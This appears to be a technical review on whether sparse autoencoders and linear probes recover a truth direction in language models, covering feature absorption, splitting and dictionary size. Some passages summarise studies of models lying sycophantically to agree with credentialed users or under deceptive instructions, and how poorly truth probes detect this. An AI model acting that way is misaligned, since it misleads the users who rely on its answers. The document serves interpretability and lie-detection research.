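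These results do not show that correctness itself has several directions. A linear probe on eight dimensions still computes a single weighted sum, which corresponds to one direction in activation space. For a yes-or-no label, the first dimension of partial least squares is the difference of means, computed on standardised activations. The later dimensions can help the probe cancel irrelevant variation, which is also why logistic regression's weights differ from the difference of means. In every model, the first dimension alone came within 0.07 of the best AUROC, so the number of dimensions is a poor explanation for the weak single latents that Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2.

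Cho and colleagues also looked for the dimensions that matter causally, using distributed alignment search. This method learns k directions such that swapping the components along them between a correct and an incorrect example flips the predicted correctness. In the five models tested, the best k was 1 for GPT-2 Large, 3 for three larger models and 5 for GPT-2. They conclude that the causal part has at most five dimensions, but the best k scored only 0.009 to 0.034 higher than 32 dimensions did.

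### Whether it depends on what the model knows

Vicidomini argues that truth is closer to one-dimensional for facts the model has learned, based on a comparison between a full linear probe and a single axis, the main direction of the differences between paired true and false statements. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Statements | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts that the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
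| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set that includes obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed 32 percent of 200 CounterFact statements. Yet the gap on CounterFact is only 0.011 larger than on the common facts, and the set of common facts is small. A comparison of 14 small models on CounterFact also gives the argument little support. Vicidomini reports that within each model family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts grows. This is true of the two Llama models, but the two Granite models and the two Gemma models show the opposite pattern. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the gap and the share of known facts is only −0.08.

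The mixed dataset has a much larger effect. Vicidomini explains this by saying that truth directions differ between categories of fact, so a single axis has to be a compromise between them. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the main direction of the differences need not be the best truth direction. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the main direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. A sparse autoencoder also learns without truth labels, so it could favour t_P in a model where t_P accounts for more of the variation than t_G.

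The choice of token can also make truth look more one-dimensional than it is. Vicidomini read activations at a full stop after each statement, so that both statements in a pair ended in the same token. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average gap between the single axis and the full probe shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. The axis was then partly detecting which word came last, since its average AUROC was 0.534 at the embeddings, before the model had processed the statement, compared with exactly 0.5 with the full stop.

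### Probes that fail on other datasets

A probe can be very accurate on the dataset it was trained on and useless on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other sets, SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (factual claims). They then trained probes on several datasets together, leaving out the one they tested on. The table gives average AUROCs on the three test sets.

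| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |

Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets raised scores for the five larger models to between 0.73 and 0.91 but barely helped for the GPT-2 models. Either size or instruction tuning could explain the difference, since the larger models were all instruction-tuned and the GPT-2 models were not. Either way, GPT-2 is a poor place to look for a general correctness latent, because even probes trained with labels find little sign of a general direction there.

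The signal was usually present in each dataset but lay in a different direction in each one. On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. A score well below 0.5 means the probe ranks many examples in reverse, as happens with negated statements.

Ying and colleagues tested transfer between more varied kinds of truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their data covers five types:

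- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** telling a jury the correct information is right.

Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but they all did only slightly better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

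One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a user with impressive credentials suggested an answer. They compared cases where the model abandoned its original answer with cases where the user's suggestion matched it. The results were similar when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. On those questions, the sycophantic answers were false and the honest ones true, so a general truth probe should have separated them.

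The other was expectation-inverted lying, where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as a lie because it violates the user's expectation. A perfect detector of plain truth would score 0 on this dataset, and a perfect detector of honesty in this sense would score 1. A result of 0.55 suggests that the probes don't consistently track either one under this prompt. Low scores here are not evidence against a truth direction in the same way that low scores on sycophancy are.

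Post-training seems to make sycophantic lying harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on the four types of truth other than ethical truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

The covariance-weighted cosine described earlier predicts these successes and failures well. Across the pairs of datasets that Ying and colleagues tested, it explained 98 percent of the variance in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. If a dataset's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores will usually separate them well too.

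Ordinary cosines were close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs that transferred very well. For example, the probe for definitional truth reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. Cho and colleagues report an ordinary cosine of 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions and call them essentially orthogonal. That cosine is weak evidence that the two probes measure different things, and their poor transfer is much better evidence. A low ordinary cosine between a latent's encoder direction and a probe is similarly inconclusive.

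### When the model has instructions to lie

A probe's direction may also depend on whether it tracks the truth of a statement or the answer the model is about to give. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements as true or false under a neutral prompt, a prompt to be honest, and a prompt to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97 percent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 10 percent under the deceptive one.

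Linear probes could predict the model's answer from its activations under all three prompts, most accurately around layer 14 of 32. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts internally and that its later layers reverse the answer. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the answer is usually the opposite of the truth, so a probe for the answer is almost a truth probe with its sign reversed. One could test their interpretation by training a probe under the honest prompt and applying it under the deceptive one. The probe would still rank true statements above false ones if it tracked truth, but would mostly reverse that ranking if it tracked the planned answer.

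The same study compared the average strength of each latent across prompts, using dictionaries of about 128,000 latents per layer for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The averages for the honest and neutral prompts had cosine similarities above 0.95 at every layer. In Llama, the deceptive prompt shifted the averages sharply between layers 10 and 16. A few latents were strongly active under one instruction and almost inactive under the other.

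Long and colleagues describe these latents as part of a compact "honesty subspace", but they averaged over true and false statements together and used the same statements under each prompt. The comparison therefore finds latents that respond to the instruction, perhaps including the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt. A latent that fires on every deceptive prompt would have an AUROC of 0.5 for truth among those prompts. Its low cosine with a truth probe would be expected, because it tracks the instruction rather than the truth of the statement.

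### The case for a general direction

Poor transfer does not prove that a general truth direction is missing, because a narrow dataset may not distinguish that direction from others that work equally well on it. For example, t_G + t_P works as well as t_G on affirmative statements, and the difference appears only on negated ones. Ying and colleagues make the same argument for truth as a whole. They trained one probe on all their domains together, including the two kinds of lying, and it performed about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

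They conclude that truth directions ranging from general to domain-specific coexist, and they call this the truthfulness spectrum. To find the general directions, they trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. The first direction had accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00 across the domains, and several further perpendicular directions also worked broadly. After removing these shared directions, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others.

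A probe that works on every domain in its training data could still be a sum of narrow directions. Suppose the model has m perpendicular truth directions, one per domain, and no general one. Their sum separates true from false in every domain, and its cosine with each narrow direction is 1/√m. With five domains the cosine is 0.45, so a dictionary with a perfect latent for each domain would seem to match the probe poorly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction could be a combination of this kind.

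A domain left out of the training data provides a better test, because a sum of unrelated narrow directions should not work there. The jointly trained probes of Cho and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence for a shared direction, since they reached 0.73 to 0.91 on datasets they had not seen. Bürger and colleagues provide further evidence with a detector based on t_G, which they trained on simple statements and tested on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's replies in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent concealing termites. It correctly classified 94 percent of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression.

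In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that not all models had a truth direction that stayed consistent under negation and other logical changes, though more capable models seemed to have more consistent ones. Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to question answering. So the kind of training data matters as well as the number of datasets, and TruthfulQA, which focuses on common misconceptions, may be an unusually narrow dataset to train on.

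### Comparing latents with a subspace

A low cosine similarity between a latent and a probe trained on one dataset may be due to the probe. A fairer comparison would use a direction learned from affirmative and negated statements in many domains and confirmed on a held-out domain. For comparison with decoder directions, it should be a difference of means, balanced across domains and across affirmative and negated statements.

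Another option is to compare each latent with a subspace that contains several truth directions. A researcher can compute a difference of means for each domain and form, then find k perpendicular unit vectors that span the main directions among them. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix U, the share of a latent's direction d that lies in the subspace is

share = ‖Uᵀd‖² / ‖d‖²

The share is 1 if the direction lies entirely within the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. With k = 1, this is just the squared cosine. If the directions are not perpendicular, a matrix T with those directions as its columns gives the same result:

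share = dᵀT(TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀd / ‖d‖²

The table applies this to the plane of t_G and t_P, assuming they are perpendicular and equally long. The vector u has the same length and is perpendicular to both, but is unrelated to truth.

| Latent's direction | Cosine with t_G | Cosine with the affirmative-only direction | Share in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_G | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| t_G + t_P | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
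| t_G + u | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| t_P | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

A latent along t_G + t_P and a latent along t_G + u have the same cosine with the general truth direction, t_G. Their shares differ, because only the first consists entirely of truth-related directions.

Larger subspaces produce higher shares by chance. In n dimensions, a random direction has an average share of k/n in a k-dimensional subspace. For a plane, the highest share among m random directions is roughly 2 ln(m)/n, or about 0.005 for 16,384 latents in 3,584 dimensions. As with single cosines, shuffled labels give a more realistic baseline when used to fit subspaces of the same size.

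A latent can have a high share without representing truth. For example, a latent along t_P lies entirely in the plane, but it fires on true affirmative statements and false negated ones, so its AUROC is close to 0.5 on a balanced mixture. Latents with high shares therefore need to be tested on labelled affirmative and negated statements. If no latent in a dictionary has a share above the baseline, that is much stronger evidence against a single truth latent than a low cosine with one probe would be.

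## Feature splitting, absorption and dictionary size

Even if a model stores truth along one general direction, a sparse autoencoder may not learn a single latent that covers it. Sparse autoencoders often divide a general concept among several narrower latents, which is called feature splitting. They also learn general latents that fail to fire on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent fires instead and contributes the general direction as part of its own. This is called feature absorption. The sparsity penalty encourages both, and both tend to increase with dictionary size, so a larger dictionary is not an obvious remedy.

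### Why a general latent falls silent

Suppose a model adds a unit vector t to its activation after any true statement. After a statement that names the correct capital of a country, it also adds a unit vector c, perpendicular to t. Such a statement is always true, so c never appears without t. A dictionary could have one latent along t and another along either c or the normalized sum, (t + c)/√2. Both dictionaries can rebuild the activations exactly, but they differ in the total strength of their active latents, which determines the L1 penalty.

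| Statement | Activation | Total with latents along t and c | Total with latents along t and t + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 100°C at sea level. | t | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is the capital of France. | t + c | 2 | 1.41 |

The dictionary with the combined latent has a lower loss on capitals and no higher loss elsewhere. Its general truth latent must not activate on correct capitals, because the combined latent already supplies t. A penalty on the number of active latents also favors this dictionary, since one active latent replaces two. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of their k places for another latent, which improves the reconstruction.

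The general latent stops firing on t + c because its encoder direction changes from t to t − c, which gives t a score of 1 and t + c a score of 0. In this example, absorption lowers the encoder's cosine with the truth direction to 0.71, while the decoder's stays at 1 because its direction is still t. If specific latents absorb truth on ten subjects, the encoder's cosine falls to 0.30.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove in *A is for Absorption* that the training objective favors full absorption. In their proof, the specific latent takes over a share δ of the general direction. On t + c, the general latent then fires with strength 1 − δ and the specific one with strength 1, for a total of 2 − δ. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the penalty falls steadily as δ grows. The total reaches 1 at full absorption because the specific latent's decoder direction can grow longer.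 If all decoder directions are fixed at unit length, the total still falls as δ grows, but only to 1.41, as in the table.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoders recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption affected only those two.

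Absorption is often partial in less tidy data. In one experiment, the general feature varied in strength. When both features had strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at only 0.22, and the general latent stopped firing once the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. In another experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. The general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when only the general feature was present.

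This experiment matters for truth because few features, except perhaps those for single memorised facts, guarantee that a statement is true. A topic feature does not, but most statements about capital cities in ordinary text are true, so a latent for that topic could still absorb part of the truth direction. In a test set where half the statements are false, the latent would fire on true and false ones alike. Its decoder vector would have a noticeable cosine similarity with the truth direction, but the latent would be almost useless as a truth classifier.

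### Truth mixed with topics

Absorption leaves a general latent in place, but a dictionary can also lack one. Suppose each statement's activation contains a topic vector of length 1, plus 0.3t if the statement is true or −0.3t if it is false. A dictionary with separate latents for topics, truth and falsehood needs a total strength of 1.3 for each statement. A dictionary with two latents per topic, such as "true statement about capitals" and "false statement about capitals", needs only 1.04.

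For 100 topics, the separate design needs 102 latents and the mixed design needs 200. A small dictionary may therefore do better with the separate design, while a large one has room for the mixed design.

Each mixed latent's decoder direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.29 with the truth direction, so a search would find many latents with modest cosines and none with a high one. With ten equally common topics, a latent that fires only on true statements about one topic has an AUROC of 0.55 over the whole set. Five such latents for different topics together reach 0.75, and all ten reach 1. A probe's performance would therefore rise smoothly as it uses more latents, as Kantamneni and colleagues found on most of their datasets.

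The encoder directions could look very different from the decoder directions. To separate true from false statements about capitals, an encoder has to give a lot of weight to the small truth component. In this example, an encoder can fire only on true statements about capitals and still have a cosine of 0.86 with the truth direction, which a researcher would miss by comparing only decoder directions.

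Splitting alone does not have to lower decoder cosines. In an idealised model by Suvorikova and colleagues, several latents share one decoder direction and each fires on a different part of the data. If a truth latent split into ten equal parts this way, each part would have a decoder cosine of 1 with the original latent, but its firing pattern would have a similarity of only √0.1 (about 0.32) with the original's. Low decoder cosines therefore suggest that the latents contain something besides truth, such as a topic.

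Modest cosines are weak evidence of such mixing, because chance, the tilt that logistic regression gives the probe's direction, and a narrow training set for the probe can each produce them. Reading the text that activates the latents is a further check, since mixed latents should fire on recognisable kinds of true or false statement.

### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real language models using a concept with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt with two worked examples and asked for the first letter of a third word. For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at that word. They also applied dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

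For each letter, one or two latents had a clearly higher cosine similarity with the probe than the rest. Choosing latents with a 1-sparse probe gave nearly the same results. But no dictionary's latents matched the probes. In low-L0 dictionaries, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and the reverse was true in high-L0 dictionaries.

One latent appeared to detect words that start with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short", although the S probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent usually did, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

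Chanin and colleagues checked that the model used this component. They measured how far the score of the correct letter exceeded the average score of the others, then switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent reduced this margin by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the S direction from the "short" latent, switching off that latent no longer had a significant effect.

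A search by cosine would probably miss the "short" latent. Its cosine of 0.12 is only slightly higher than the 0.09 or so expected from the best match among 16,384 random directions in a model of this size. Chanin and colleagues report that most absorbing latents have cosines between 0.05 and 0.15.

To measure how often absorption happens, they followed four steps:

1. Find the latent or group of latents that best detects a letter.
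2. Collect the words on which all of these are silent but the probe is right.
3. On each of these words, find the latent whose removal most reduces the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if that latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 and its cosine with the probe is above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in those with lower L0. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words on which the main latent still fires weakly and words on which several latents absorb the direction together.

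The study also found ordinary splitting. One dictionary had one latent for words that begin with a lower-case L and another for words that begin with an upper-case L. Using both latents instead of one raised the probe's F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues count an extra latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. That threshold would miss a truth feature divided among dozens of latents, because each would add too little.

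The first-letter results make absorption a poor explanation for a dictionary with no truth-aligned latent. Judging by the ratio above, the main S latent had a decoder cosine of about 0.6 with its probe, even though it failed to fire on some words that start with S. If absorption affected truth in the same way, a search should find one clearly aligned latent that fails to fire on some true statements. But training may be more likely to produce latents for first letters, because almost every word has one, while only some tokens complete a true or false statement.

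### Dictionaries that are too narrow or too sparse

Latents can also mix features that merely tend to occur together. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies this in dictionaries that are too narrow to give every feature its own latent. In one artificial dataset, the presence of one feature raised the chance of another from 10 to 20 percent. With a weak L1 penalty, the latent for the more common feature picked up part of the other one's direction. A penalty 100 times stronger prevented this, and a dictionary with enough latents learned both features correctly.

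Mixing two features in one latent can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose feature B occurs only alongside feature A, on a fifth of A's occurrences, and the dictionary has a latent for A but none for B. If that latent contains only A's direction, the squared error from B averages 0.2 when A is present. Adding 0.2 of B's direction to the latent lowers this average to 0.16, because the reconstruction is closer when B is present and overshoots only slightly when B is absent.

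The latent for A now has a cosine of 0.2 with B. If A were encyclopaedic prose and B were truth, the dictionary would have no truth latent, but its latent for encyclopaedic prose would have a cosine of 0.2 with the truth direction. That is about as high as the best match Nayan and colleagues found for evaluation awareness. A cosine of this size could therefore come from a latent that has only a statistical connection to the target.

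A dictionary with enough latents can have the same problem if too few of them may fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five artificial features, of which two are present on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. A second autoencoder started from that correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, but training moved it away, and its latents began to include parts of correlated features.

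Negative correlations cause mixing too. If two features rarely occur together, the latent for each may include a negative component of the other. Suppose true statements are less common in fiction. In a dictionary with a low L0, a truth latent could then include a negative component of the fiction direction, which would lower its cosine with the truth direction. Latents for fiction would also point slightly away from truth.

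Reconstruction error does not reveal the problem. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, the researchers set the L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder had an average squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder built from the correct features had 4.88, so choosing the one with the lower error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

*Sparse but Wrong* instead proposes choosing the L0 that minimises the overlap between decoder directions and activations. In a clean dictionary, most decoder directions should barely overlap with any given activation, because most features are absent from it. Mixing increases this overlap. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best sparse probes. The paper concludes that most commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0. Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but in the artificial data it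 left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them.

This could partly explain why Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from dictionaries with more active latents. The highest available L0 may still not be the best choice for finding a truth latent. In the first-letter study, average results were best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and a rare letter such as Z did best at the lowest L0. A search for a truth latent would therefore need to try several values.

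### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger dictionary can contain features that a smaller one lacks, or it can divide the same features more finely. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguished these cases by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, it contains new information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates information the smaller dictionary already represents.

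The highest cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and any in the smaller dictionary usually predicts which of these happens. For GPT-2 small, Leask and colleagues treated latents with a maximum below 0.7 as new. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary half that size. One of them fired on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had similarities of about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10 percent.

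The other latents mostly represented information already in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. Sometimes one latent had split into two. In other cases, a latent in the larger dictionary had high cosine similarity with several in the smaller one, which suggests that it combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one needs to fire.

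The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The first autoencoder, trained on GPT-2 small, had 49,152 latents, and the second rebuilt each of their directions from about four of its own 2,304 units. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into several units, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. The 2,304 units were similar to the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about that size.

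The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the combinations are approximate. They were still informative, because a language model given descriptions of the units that made up a latent could pick out that latent's description from five options 73 percent of the time.

If the latents in a large dictionary mix truth with topics, a second autoencoder trained on the dictionary's decoder directions might contain a single unit for truth. A researcher could compare its units with a truth direction, just as with ordinary latents.

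Leask and colleagues also tested how well a single latent could classify text in eight datasets, for example by the sentiment of a product review or the language of a passage. They call the relationship between dictionary size and accuracy "complex and dataset dependent". As their GPT-2 small dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, reconstruction error fell by more than half, but single-latent accuracy did not improve consistently.

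If a dictionary lacks a truth latent, a larger one may add it or may divide truth further among topics. The two outcomes are easy to distinguish by comparing the best decoder cosine across dictionary sizes. It would jump at some size if a truth latent appeared, and decline gradually if truth were divided further.

### Whether another training run would find it

A sparse autoencoder's latents also depend on its random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in initialization and matched each latent in one with a latent in the other. They counted two latents as the same feature if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired them, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

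Two training runs of a 131,000-latent dictionary on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model shared only 30 percent of their features. For dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any other run. Many of these latents had clear meanings, so a feature's absence from one dictionary does not mean that the model lacks it.

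Leask and colleagues found much better agreement, with 94 percent of latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries closely matching a latent in another dictionary of the same size. Their autoencoders were mostly smaller and used an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK autoencoders. When Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on GPT-2, those also agreed better than TopK ones. The 30 percent figure therefore does not generalize to every kind of dictionary.

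Agreement between runs fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could fire at once, and rose with longer training. In the earlier preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025) conclude that sparse autoencoders seem to diverge with scale. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because it tends to increase with longer training and with fewer active latents, and both changes made the runs agree more closely.

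Most searches for truth-related latents use a single dictionary per layer. If a truth latent had a 30 percent chance of appearing in each run, one search would usually miss it, and five independent runs would all miss it about 17 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all Gemma Scope dictionaries used the same random seed, so trying other sizes from that collection does not count as independent runs.

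### Features with more than one dimension

A larger dictionary could also use up its extra latents on features that are not single directions. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in some models' activations. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study such curves and surfaces, called feature manifolds, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. An autoencoder can cover a circle with a few latents, but it can reduce its loss slightly by using dozens, each firing on a short arc.

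In their mathematical model, training gives each new latent to whichever feature reduces the loss most. If every feature is a single direction, latents go to features in order of how often they occur, and a dictionary of N latents represents N features. If every feature is a manifold, the number of features represented can grow more slowly:

D ∝ N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

Here α measures how quickly features become rarer down the list, and β measures how quickly the loss on a manifold falls as the manifold gets more latents. The formula applies when β is smaller than α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would represent only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold took so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million represented only 3 million features.

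Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real dictionaries behave this way, and their experiments give reasons to doubt it. When artificial features varied in strength, as features in real models seem to, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Gemma Scope dictionaries also contain few pairs of latents with nearly identical decoder directions. Such pairs would be common if many latents covered the same small manifold.

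The two-dimensional truth subspace that Bürger and colleagues found would need about four latents by this rule, two for each dimension. That could explain why there is no single truth latent, but not why truth would be split among hundreds of latents. Other manifolds could also have an indirect effect, by using up latents that might otherwise have represented truth.

### Matryoshka autoencoders as a repair

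Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent absorption by changing what the latents must reconstruct. Training puts the latents in a fixed order. The first few must rebuild the activation as well as they can by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these groups:

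L = β₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + β₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + sparsity penalty

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest group, x̂₂ the one from the next, and the weights β determine how much each group counts.

In the capitals example, suppose the first group contains the general truth latent and a later group contains the latent for correct capitals. If the general latent does not fire on "Paris is the capital of France", the first group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires, only c is missing and the error is 1. Firing raises the total strength from 1.41 to 2, but with β₁ = 1 it still lowers the overall loss unless the sparsity coefficient λ exceeds about 1.7. In an ordinary autoencoder, absorption reduces the loss for any positive λ.

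*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests the idea on artificial data like that of Chanin and colleagues. The Matryoshka autoencoder avoided the absorption seen in an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B showed much less absorption and splitting than other designs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. They were usually the best or nearly the best at sparse probing, and their results held steady or improved as the dictionaries grew.

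A Matryoshka dictionary still might not contain a truth latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that different training runs are not guaranteed to learn the same useful features. *HiPACE* (2026), a mathematical analysis of absorption, points out that the first latent aligns with the general feature only under an extra assumption about the data or the training.

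The truth latent would also have to be in one of the early groups, which tend to learn whatever most reduces the error on ordinary text. If truth accounts for little of the variation in that text, its latent may come late in the order, where it has less protection. A small early group is also a narrow dictionary, so its latents could mix correlated features in the way that *Feature Hedging* describes. These dictionaries are worth including in a search for truth, but failing to find the latent in one would not be conclusive.

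### How to measure absorption for truth

None of the studies described so far measures absorption for truth. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* suggests splitting only as a possibility, and it studied answerability, not truth. The first-letter method would need some changes to work for truth, because a statement can be true or false and its activation contains much besides truth.

Chanin and colleagues describe a version of their measure that needs no interventions. It calculates how much of the probe's score each latent supplies. For truth, a researcher could apply this to pairs of statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Egypt", with each country appearing equally often in true and false statements. If w is the direction of a truth probe, latent i's share of the difference within a pair is

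shareᵢ = (fᵢ,true − fᵢ,false)(dᵢ · w) / ((x_true − x_false) · w)

Working with differences removes whatever the two activations have in common. It also counts latents for false statements, which get a positive share if they point away from truth. The shares of all the latents, plus the share in the reconstruction error, add up to 1, so they account for the probe's whole signal. Shares can be negative. They are unstable for pairs that the probe barely separates, so the analysis should use only pairs that the probe separates clearly.

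The researcher would first choose the best truth latents on half of a set of affirmative and negated statements about many topics. They would then search the other half for pairs that the probe ranks correctly but in which the chosen latents have a share near zero. If another latent has a large share, such as more than half, the pair is a case of absorption. Switching off that latent, with and without its component along the truth direction, would show whether the model uses the component.

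The same calculation would help separate absorption from the other explanations, because they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Best decoder cosines | When the best-aligned latents fire |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | One high, others low | On most true statements, with gaps for particular facts |
| Splitting with a shared direction | Several high | Each on a different kind of true statement |
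| Truth mixed with topics | Many modest | Each on true, or false, statements about one topic |
| Too few latents, or too low an L0 | Many modest | On text that tends to accompany truth, whether or not the statement is true |

The researcher should repeat the measurement with several dictionary sizes, L0 values and random seeds, and include a Matryoshka dictionary. Running the same procedure on first letters would be a useful control. If it finds the letter latents and their gaps but no truth latent in the same dictionaries, the failure to find a truth latent is unlikely to come from the method.

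## Truth signal lost in sparse reconstruction

Splitting and absorption spread truth over several latents but leave it in the reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder may also fail to reconstruct the truth signal at all, mainly because the signal may be too weak or too rare in ordinary text for training to reward capturing it. A probe could then find truth in the model's activations, but no latent or group of latents would contain it.

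### When a weak feature activates a latent

Suppose an activation contains a component of size δ along a latent's decoder direction, which has unit length, and no other latent covers that direction. If the latent fires with strength a, the component contributes

(δ − a)² + λa

to the loss of an autoencoder with an L1 penalty of weight λ. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best strength is

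a = δ − λ/2

as long as δ exceeds λ/2. For smaller components the best strength is zero, so the latent stays silent. A silent latent leaves a loss of δ², while the best active one leaves λδ − λ²/4. The difference is the gain from having the latent:

gain = (δ − λ/2)²

The table gives the results for λ = 2.

| Component (δ) | Latent's strength (a) | Share of the component rebuilt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
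| 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 17% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 9 |

A component of size 1.2 is strong enough to activate its latent, but the latent reconstructs only a sixth of it. The resulting reduction in training loss is also 225 times smaller than for a component of size 4, so training only weakly favors creating the latent.

Other sparsity methods have thresholds too. JumpReLU applies a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. The best active latent reconstructs the whole component, of size δ, and reduces the loss by δ² − λ, so reconstructing a component smaller than √λ would increase the loss. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent is active only if it is among the k strongest on that token.

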